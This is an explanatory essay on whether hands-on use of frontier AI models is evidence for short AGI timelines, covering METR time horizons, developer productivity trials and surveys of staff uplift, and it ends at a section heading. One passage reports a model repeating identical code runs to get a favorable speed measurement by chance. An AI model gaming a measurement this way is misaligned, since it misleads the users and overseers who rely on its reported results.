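# Hands-on experience with frontier AI models as evidence for short timelines

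## What "feeling the AGI" means and why it might count as evidence

"Feeling the AGI" is an AI industry phrase for being convinced, largely by contact with current models, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at most mental work) is near. Many people who build AI models or use them all day describe something like this, and they tend to have short AI timelines, meaning they expect AGI, or something close to it, within a few years. What is such an experience evidence of? How far should someone who lacks it defer to people who seem better placed to know, that is, move their own forecast toward those people's forecasts?

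The phrase "feel the AGI" spread from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that he repeated it constantly at work and led employees in chanting it at the 2022 holiday party, and that staff made an emoji of it for the office chat. They took the phrase to mean that OpenAI was on the cusp of its ultimate goal. Max Read's *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama* reprints the passage.

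Users of LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI timelines, later tried to define the phrase in a thread called *What is the best / most proper definition of “Feeling the AGI” there is?*. One answer was salience. Many people agree, when reminded, that transformative AI is probably coming, but still make twenty-year plans that assume it isn't. Someone who feels the AGI remembers without the reminder. A less flattering answer was that feeling the AGI means getting caught in an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because everyone around them holds it. Another user objected that they had thought carefully about timelines and also had an emotional reaction to the result, and saw no conflict. The defender of the cascade reading replied that the issue was whether they had based their predicted date on the emotion, not whether they felt it.

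On the salience reading, the feeling only describes how well a person acts on a forecast they already have, so it is not evidence about dates. On the cascade reading, it is evidence about the person's colleagues. The believers instead claim that contact with the models is itself a reason to expect AGI soon.

### What a user can observe

A forecast of AGI has to combine estimates of how capable today's models are, how fast they are improving, and how much more they must improve.

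Users see most directly what a model can do now, but only on the tasks they happen to try. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research described giving AI agents two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of labor. With only occasional nudges, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. He was also trying to automate small safety research projects, where the biggest obstacle was the models' poor judgment. They made somewhat bad choices or thought work was good when it wasn't. Someone who had tried only the software projects would have judged the same models very differently from someone who had tried only the research.

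The speed of improvement is harder to judge from use. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 review for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin pointed out that moods about AI have swung wildly since 2021, somewhat independently of the technology. In October 2025 the mood was gloomy, and the public considered OpenAI's GPT-5 a flop although it was right on the existing trend. By the end of December, tens of thousands of programmers were announcing that agents finally worked, mainly because of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 benchmarks, had been rising quickly and fairly steadily since September 2024.

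Wiblin's explanation is that the chance of a mistake at each step fell until delegating a long task became quicker than doing it oneself. A hypothetical example shows how gradual improvement can feel sudden. Suppose a job has 50 steps and an agent can't repair its errors. If the agent gets each step right 97% of the time, it finishes the whole job 22% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 61% of the time. A user who tries these two agents two months apart will feel that a nuisance has become a useful assistant. The agent will in fact be much more useful, but the user may well be wrong about how fast AI is progressing.

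A user can hardly observe the remaining distance to AGI, because it depends on obstacles that nobody has reached yet. A commenter under *A Bear Case*, a skeptical LessWrong post from 2025, recalled that when they looked at GPT-3.5 in 2022, they could not imagine any further progress that would not lead straight to superintelligence. Two and a half years later, the same person thought the approach was levelling off well short of AGI.

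The much-quoted reversal by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer and AI researcher, also looks a bit different if we separate how capable current tools are from how far off AGI is. In October 2025 he said that working agents were a decade off. As Simon Willison noted on his blog that month, Karpathy was using "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern you would hire. Two months later, after trying the new coding tools, Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin treats this as a complete change of view, but the December remark was about how much the tools could already do for a programmer, and it didn't include a new date for agents of the kind Karpathy had described.

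### How much one impression should move a forecast

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is. Multiplying the original odds of the claim by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

In an example with invented numbers, someone starts with a 30% probability that timelines are short, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. They think the latest model would impress a heavy user with probability 0.9 if timelines are short and 0.6 if they are long, since a model can be very impressive and still a long way from AGI. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so learning that one heavy user is impressed raises the odds to about 0.64, which is a probability of about 39%.

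If ten colleagues try the model and all ten are impressed, multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each of them is double counting, because they have all looked at the same model. It would multiply the odds by about 58 and give a probability of about 96%. A person whose whole office is excited makes roughly this mistake. The colleagues' agreement helps to rule out that the first user was just easily pleased, but at most it can establish that the model really is that good. The forecaster still has to ask how much likelier so good a model is in a world with short timelines than in one with long timelines. If it is one and a half times as likely, the forecast stops at 39%, however many colleagues are impressed.

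With the same invented numbers, a user is unimpressed with probability 0.1 if timelines are short and 0.4 if they are long, so a single unimpressed user lowers the probability of short timelines from 30% to about 10%. When most users would be impressed whether timelines are short or long, an unimpressed user is stronger evidence than an impressed one.

In practice, people mostly disagree about what the two probabilities should be. Suppose two people noticed in early 2025 that they still had no AI assistant able to book meetings or do the shopping. This was decent evidence for longer timelines to the one who believed useful assistants would arrive years before superintelligence, but close to no evidence to the one who expected AI companies to automate their own research first and work on assistants later. They had the same experience with the products, and more hours of use would not resolve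 their disagreement.

### Whether to defer to people inside the companies

The case for deferring to staff at AI companies is stronger than for heavy users in general. Staff work with unreleased models, and many use them daily, so they see current capabilities some months before the public does. A few have also seen early results from the next model. This is probably the best part of the argument, because those results are evidence of how fast models are improving, which ordinary users are least able to see.

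But staff have money and careers that depend on the answer. *A Bear Case* argues that the companies must keep attracting investment and end up "buying their own propaganda", which is why they come across as sincere. A commenter under the post replied that a larger number of people desperately want AI to be a smaller deal than it is, which also seems true. Staff also share a culture. Will Douglas Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, called AGI a dream "unmoored from reality" and saw parallels with conspiracy thinking. That goes too far as a description of people who can point to working products, but a milder version is hard to dismiss. People who already expected AGI were more likely to take jobs at these companies, and once there they found colleagues who chanted about it at parties. If such people would be impressed with probability 0.95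 in a short-timeline world and 0.9 in a long one (invented numbers again), then one of their reports raises a 30% forecast of short timelines only to 31%.

Some heavy users outside the companies also dispute the premise that employees have more experience. They argued in 2025 that most employees have jobs other than getting as much work as possible out of AI agents and watching how that changes, and that the companies were more cautious than hobbyists about letting agents act freely on their machines. An outsider who ran agents every day could therefore know more about them than a typical employee, though less than the minority of staff who worked on agents with unreleased models. This argument is weaker now. According to Wiblin, Anthropic reports that Claude writes 80% of its code, so few of its engineers can be unfamiliar with agents. The argument still holds in part, because using a tool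 routinely is different from testing its limits.

Anthropic also made the clearest insider forecast. In a March 2025 post about its advice to the White House science office, the company wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". By powerful AI it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work on their own for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It is unclear how confident Anthropic was in the date, since it wrote in the formal submission only that such systems "could emerge" by then, and Amodei wrote in his essay that they might take much longer.

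Greenblatt replied in November 2025 with Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He took the forecast to mean a probability of about 50%. His test was whether AI could do essentially all of an AI company's research and development by the start of July 2027, and he put his own probability of that at around 6%, though he thought powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years. He also knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark with timelines as short as the official ones, so deferring to insiders gives different forecasts depending on which insiders are chosen.

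Greenblatt's main argument was that the forecast needed progress far above trend. Extrapolating the length of task that AI could complete half the time gave about 16 hours by the end of 2026, whereas Anthropic's date seemed to require fully automated research engineering by then. He expected a long tail of awkward skills after that, so AI might do almost everything in engineering, very impressively, well before it could do all of it. He also considered an objection that more or less puts "feeling the AGI" into words: agents could barely do software engineering eighteen months ago, now they are decent, and "the AIs seem pretty close when I look at them". He had some sympathy with this, because the trend was short and someone might have picked it out because it looked neat. The objection made him more uncertain, but he did not accept Anthropic's date.

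In his April 2026 post, he nearly doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. His reasons included benchmark results above his expectations and his own runs with agents. He had expected AI to manage tasks about 4 times longer on software work that is easy to check than on standard test tasks, but the ratio now looked more like 20. So hands-on evidence helped move a careful forecaster who had only public models to work with toward Anthropic's view, though he remained well short of it. The forecast itself remains open until the middle of 2027.

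### Users whose experience lengthened their timelines

Using the models does not reliably produce short timelines. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote in the June essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that he had spent probably over a hundred hours building small tools with language models, and that the experience had lengthened his timelines. He wanted them to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and co-write essays. They were "5/10" at these jobs and did not improve with use. A human editor notices small things and gets better over six months, but a model loses whatever it has learned about its user's taste when the session ends. He compared working with one to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next student.

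On this basis, Patel gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. Two Anthropic researchers had told him to expect the tax-filing agent by the end of 2026. He bet against them, but granted that he was not at the labs and might be missing something.

Daniel Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, answered that this was a "skill issue", to be expected after only a hundred hours. That reply is weak because it lets believers dismiss any disappointed user as not having tried hard enough. But Patel makes a related point, that some people are too pessimistic because they have not tried the smartest models in the fields they know best. Greenblatt, commenting on the essay, objected more specifically that some extra training would probably fix the podcast tasks, but nobody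 had packaged it as an easy feature. Patel might therefore have mistaken a gap in the products for a limit of the technology.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, agreed with most of Patel's observations but still gave even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job by the end of 2028. He expected AI to speed up AI research before then, and editing transcripts with AI provides no evidence about whether it will.

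*A Bear Case* went further than Patel by explaining why favorable impressions might be worthless. Companies can make a model seem smarter by giving it a nicer personality. Users also supply much of the sense themselves when they choose the good reading of a vague answer or the one good idea out of ten. The post describes initial admiration for the reports of OpenAI's Deep Research tool, followed by the discovery that their substance was mostly poor. Other forum skeptics that year cited everyday errors, such as a model's failure to account for the fact that an event in 2025 could not have caused one in 2024.

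Their predictions have had mixed success, and have done badly in software and mathematics. *A Bear Case* held that agents fail once a codebase gets complex, and predicted that each new GPT model would bring little beyond minor conveniences and meaningless benchmark gains. GPT-5 did disappoint people, but benchmark scores kept improving on trend and agents became useful within months. The post also doubted that AI would innovate on its own or that longer reasoning would solve mathematics, and conceded that being wrong about mathematics might invalidate the rest of its argument. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. The complaint that progress was slow and incremental has held up no better.

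Patel's diagnosis was weakened more subtly. Wiblin could find no progress on continual learning before the December 2025 jump, so the lack of it had not been blocking useful software work. Patel held to his position that month in an essay that Vasco Grilo reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describing himself as moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term. His case is stronger outside software, where Wiblin's review found models still struggling with messy jobs such as running a real shop, with its staff, suppliers and paperwork. Greenblatt's complaint about judgment concerns much the same weakness. The dates for Patel's two bets have not yet arrived.

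## 2025 to early 2026: users' impressions against time horizons and controlled trials

Greenblatt extrapolated the length of task that AI could complete using the 50% time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", a remark quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR has also run two trials of how much AI speeds up programmers, so we can compare users' impressions from 2025 and early 2026 with measured results.

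### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took people 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading program by writing code for graphics chips took 8 hours. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the average time of those who succeeded as the task's length. Then it ran 13 AI models on the same tasks.

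Models succeed less often on longer tasks. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the time t that a skilled person needs:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Horizons for 80% success were roughly five times shorter, which would be about 10 minutes for that model.

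The 50 minutes describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually works several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, some of which the model may always complete and others never. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So one programmer could truthfully report that GPT-5 always works while another, with jobs of the same length, reports that it never does.

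### The trend, and how far to trust it

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. That figure is now out of date. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. When METR revised its task suite in early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

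The slowdown has not come yet. METR's latest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, from November 20. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the update's main figures, citing The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the seven-month doubling had continued from March 2025, the horizon would now be about six hours.

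The figures for the models in between come partly from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after its author joined METR.

| Model | When METR measured it | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
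| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week | Faisal |

The individual horizon estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to be difficult for it, and by May 2026 METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error of 2.3 times shifts the forecast date of any given horizon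 by only a little over four months.

Equal multiples of a time horizon also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth in time horizons before 2025 therefore overstates how much models improved. This doesn't account for the growth since then, because the strongest models had already passed 30 minutes.

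What I'd call the main limit is that METR's tasks are unusually tidy.

The tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can score nearly all of them. They also need little background knowledge, so the times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

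No one has established what time horizon would amount to full automation of a job. At the current rate, a one-month horizon is about seven months away and a one-year horizon is about twenty months away. People who accept the same trend can therefore disagree by more than a year about when a job would be fully automated, even if they agree that the trend will continue.

### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran METR's first trial between February and June 2025 and published it that July as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were mature, averaged over a million lines of code, and had strict standards for contributions.

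Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers worked on 246 tasks in total, which took about two hours each.

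The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A task that takes an hour without AI would have taken about 71 minutes with it, while the developers' estimate implied 48. The measured times came from the developers' own reports on each task, so their overall impression contradicted their own records.

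Such a mistake is possible partly because nobody does the same task twice. A developer who fixes a bug with AI in 70 minutes has to imagine how long it would have taken without AI. The developers were wrong about the direction of the effect, but people without their experience were further off. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

A careful reading of METR's own benchmark gave less reason for optimism. On the few internal METR coding tasks that Kwa and colleagues used to test models, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. By that rough ratio, a task that took one of the 16 developers two hours might take a contractor 10 to 36 hours, far beyond the models' time horizon of under an hour. A model can still help with a task it can't finish alone, but this gap makes it less surprising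 that the models didn't help the developers much.

Becker and colleagues did not generalize their result to other settings. They examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this kind of work. A newcomer to a small project might have gained a lot from the same tools, and later models might have sped up even these developers.

The trial also provides very little evidence about timelines. A developer who wrongly believes a model saved ten minutes may still be right that it fixed a bug last year's model couldn't. The trial does undermine self-reports of uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a worker's speed. The developers believed their uplift was 1.25, but it was about 0.84. Such errors became more important in 2026, when forecasters began to rely less on time horizons and more on estimates of uplift.

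### Karpathy's reversal

Programmers' opinions changed during the following winter. In October 2025 Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he described them as alien tools. He may have been responding to a real change in the agents, or impressions like his may just be unstable.

The tools had certainly changed. The time horizon rose from a little over two hours for GPT-5, released in August, to about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November. Karpathy's change of mind would have been much less credible if he had had no new models to try. Many other people made similar announcements that December.

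But the improvement that astonished people was only a little more than a doubling of the time horizon, about what the trend predicted. The horizon had grown somewhat more between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, by a factor of about 2.7, and the public had called GPT-5 a flop. This fits Wiblin's explanation that people notice when a tool becomes worth delegating to. Karpathy's reversal is decent evidence that agents passed that point for good programmers in late 2025, but poor evidence of how fast they were improving.

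Cotra, who was working from the trend, also had to change her mind that winter. On January 14 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By March 5, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her software forecasts were "much too conservative". A work week is about 40 hours, so the November figure is near the top of her original range. Changing one's mind within two months is therefore not in itself a sign of bad judgment. But because Cotra wrote down numbers, anyone can see how far off she was, which isn't possible with Karpathy's two remarks.

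### The follow-up trial

METR had meanwhile started a second trial in August 2025, which could have shown whether developers really were getting faster. In February, METR (2026) published results for 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

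METR reported these results as speedups of "-18%" and "-4%", where the minus sign means that tasks took less time. Some summaries misread them as slowdowns, probably because of the sign. Returning developers worked about 1.22 times as fast with AI, and new ones about 1.04 times as fast, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

METR itself thinks the data are unreliable, mainly because the developers and tasks in the study differed systematically from those left out (selection effects). More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

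A made-up example shows how much this could matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, which cuts the total from 20 hours to 14.8, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, the trial will find a saving of only 10%.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound and that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it considered the data only very weak evidence of how much more. The data were also less reliable because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI, and because developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

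The refusals are themselves hands-on evidence, and they are more convincing than an enthusiastic post because the developers gave up paid work. But they show how much developers expected AI to help, and the first trial had found that such expectations could be badly wrong. The developers may also have wanted to save effort more than time. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, and people would pay for the Uber even if traffic made it just as slow.

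### Why users and benchmarks can disagree

People disagree partly because impressions go out of date quickly. The longest measured time horizon rose from about 50 minutes to about a work week in twenty months. Someone who tried agents on day-long jobs in early 2025 and gave up may well have been right to, but their experience is little evidence of what agents can do now.

The kind of work also matters. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever scores well. This works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a clear speedup on several measures since 2024, but warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's November update supports this warning. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon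 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of the index. An employer who looked only at the index would expect too much of them.

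Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the broadest version of this complaint. He compared 80% horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI with horizons estimated from the same models' scores on Epoch's index. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a serious reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job one can safely hand over. The exact ratios deserve less weight, because they depend on converting one benchmark to another and because some real work requests may be impossible. If more than a fifth of requests of every length were impossible for anyone, no model could reach 80% success at any length.

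Finally, one absurd mistake can shape a user's opinion more than a dozen good answers, even though it hardly changes an average score. But some users run into such mistakes more often than others. Models are unusually strong at programming, and many of the people who report "feeling the AGI" are programmers.

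## Spring and summer 2026: staff estimates of AI speedup become forecasts

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland still ranked METR's time horizon as the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding. They forecast when the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive, meaning AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Most of their reasons were measurements. For example, new models had kept to the fast trend, and Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of 5.5.

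To turn that trend into a date, Kokotajlo also had to choose a horizon at which AC would arrive. He had thought AI would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% success, but cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. One year to three is about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the cut brings AC forward by about six months, perhaps a third of the total change in his forecast. He may well have been right to make the change, since the three-year figure was a guess too. But because his forecast now depends partly on his impression of a model, it can't independently confirm what heavy users feel.

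Kokotajlo and Lifland also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI would soon automate AI research. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do expect it must count slightly in its favor. This is valid, but the effect is slight because companies that size would probably employ some people who expected AC soon whether or not it was near.

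### Anthropic's 4x survey

The same month, Anthropic published a much more striking number. It appears in the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, which staff had been using since February and which Anthropic did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic had surveyed technical staff on how much more productive the model made them than having no AI at all. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. (A geometric mean gives a few enormous answers less influence than an ordinary average does.)

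The system card didn't define productivity or include the question's wording or the number of respondents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, provided some of these details. The company had polled 130 people from its research teams in March, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much output with AI on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be "somewhat lower" but didn't estimate by how much.

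Staff rated the model much lower when Anthropic asked whether it could replace a colleague. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought it could already stand in for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents.

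Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not substitute for its researchers mainly because staff had used the model extensively every day and it did not seem close to doing so. When one user asked it to speed up some code, it ran about 160 further experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a favorable measurement by chance.

Anthropic also checked several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. These checks are more informative about first impressions than the survey is, because Anthropic compared the claims with what had happened. But it checked only enthusiastic claims, so it would not have found cases where staff had underrated the model.

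### What a fourfold speedup could mean

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt responded that "4x" could refer to very different things. He cares most about serial labor acceleration, which is how many times faster staff would have to work without AI to be as useful as they are with it. The speedup applies to everything they do, including meetings and thinking. Parallel labor acceleration is how many times larger the staff would have to be instead. Having four times as many people is worth less than having the same people work four times as fast, because some work can't be split up.

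A respondent might also have been thinking of current work acceleration, meaning how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This can be very large even when AI adds little. METR gives the example of someone who spends 4 hours of a working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the week has 40 hours, that week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so the speedup is 3.9x. But the person would never have built the website by hand, and it may hardly matter to their job.

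Greenblatt guessed that serial labor acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55x. He thought that employees who had considered the question carefully would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

Even a true serial acceleration of 4x would not make AI progress four times faster. Experiments need computing power as well as researchers, and some progress comes simply from larger training runs. Greenblatt estimated that research speed is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is serial labor acceleration and C is the computing power available for experiments. He attributed about two thirds of AI progress to research of this kind and one third to scaling up training. If only L changes, then:

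progress speedup = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3

With a serial acceleration (L) of 4x, L^0.55 is about 2.15, and AI progress is about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress takes a serial acceleration of about 5.3x.

The exponent is uncertain. Greenblatt considered 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those values a 4x acceleration would speed up progress by about 1.3 to 2.1 times. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x. Even with an exponent of 0.3, doubling progress would take only about 21x. Either Anthropic thinks extra labor contributes very little to progress, or its survey did not measure serial labor acceleration. The second seems more likely, given what Greenblatt believed about informed employees.

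If Greenblatt came to believe the 4x estimate, his median for AC would drop from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI matching people at AI research and development would drop from five years to about 2.5. Almost all of this change would come from learning that AI was further along than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress afterwards. He also guessed that some people at Anthropic would lengthen their timelines if the uplift proved much lower than they believed. Measuring uplift well is therefore one of the few things that could bring the two sides closer together.

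### METR's survey and its review of Anthropic's

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about their own uplift from AI. It tried to separate the speed of their work from its value, and asked about value in three ways. One question was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answer was 3x for speed and ranged from 1.4x to 2x across the value questions.

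METR had expected the speed figure to be higher, because people use AI for quick jobs that they would otherwise have skipped. If Anthropic's 4x is a speed figure and exceeds the value figure in the same proportion, staff were producing about 1.9 to 2.7 times as much value. This conversion is crude, and the gap may be smaller at Anthropic because its question, at least as described in June, excluded projects that people took on only because of AI.

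People also found the value questions hard to answer. METR meant two of the three questions to be roughly equivalent, but the answers to them differed noticeably. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR leaned weakly toward the explanation that its staff remembered the developers' mistake in the 2025 trial and corrected for it. The staff may instead have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

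METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed a value uplift of at least 10x on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident both had overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things METR doubted agents could do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the last two. These were the most extreme answers, so the check doesn't show that a typical answer of 2x is wrong.

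Another weakness is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI or used it in unusual ways.

In May METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report for citing a smaller staff survey in arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR said the survey provided little evidence either way, because of its size and framing, its coarse answer options and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

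### An estimate from merged code

In July, Thomas Kwa, who led METR's paper on time horizons, tried to estimate uplift without relying on people's self-assessments. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025, and Kwa asked how much more research value this implied.

Kwa used a standard economic formula in which research value is q^β × r^(1−β), where q is the amount of code, r is the amount of other work and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If q grows by a factor of 8 and r stays the same, research value grows by a factor of 8^β. He set β to one half, about the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, which gives an uplift of about 2.8x.

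Kwa's estimate hardly changes with how easily code can replace other research work, staying between 2.75x and 2.91x over a reasonable range of assumptions. If code can replace other work more easily than this formula assumes, researchers would spend more of their time coding, and a smaller speedup per hour would explain the eightfold increase. The estimate fell to between 2.33x and 2.66x when Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

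The value of β matters more. If researchers spent only 30% of their time coding, the same formula would give 1.9x. The method also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Anthropic itself said that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. Correcting for this increase lowered Kwa's estimate to about 2x. Overall, he thought that uplift from coding agents was probably over 2x, with 2.5x as a reasonable central figure, and that any help with other work would raise it further.

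Kwa's colleague Nate Rush, who had worked on the 2025 trial, also found a 2x speedup plausible for a single researcher but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of one metric. Rush suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times wordier and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase in code might be closer to 2.5x than 8x. With 2.5x, Kwa's formula gives a speedup of about 1.6x, almost exactly Greenblatt's guess.

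Kwa's method still depends on people's judgment, but it turns a vague question about productivity into narrower ones. Anthropic could answer some of these, such as how many lines AI and people each write for the same function, from its own records.

### A forecast built on uplift

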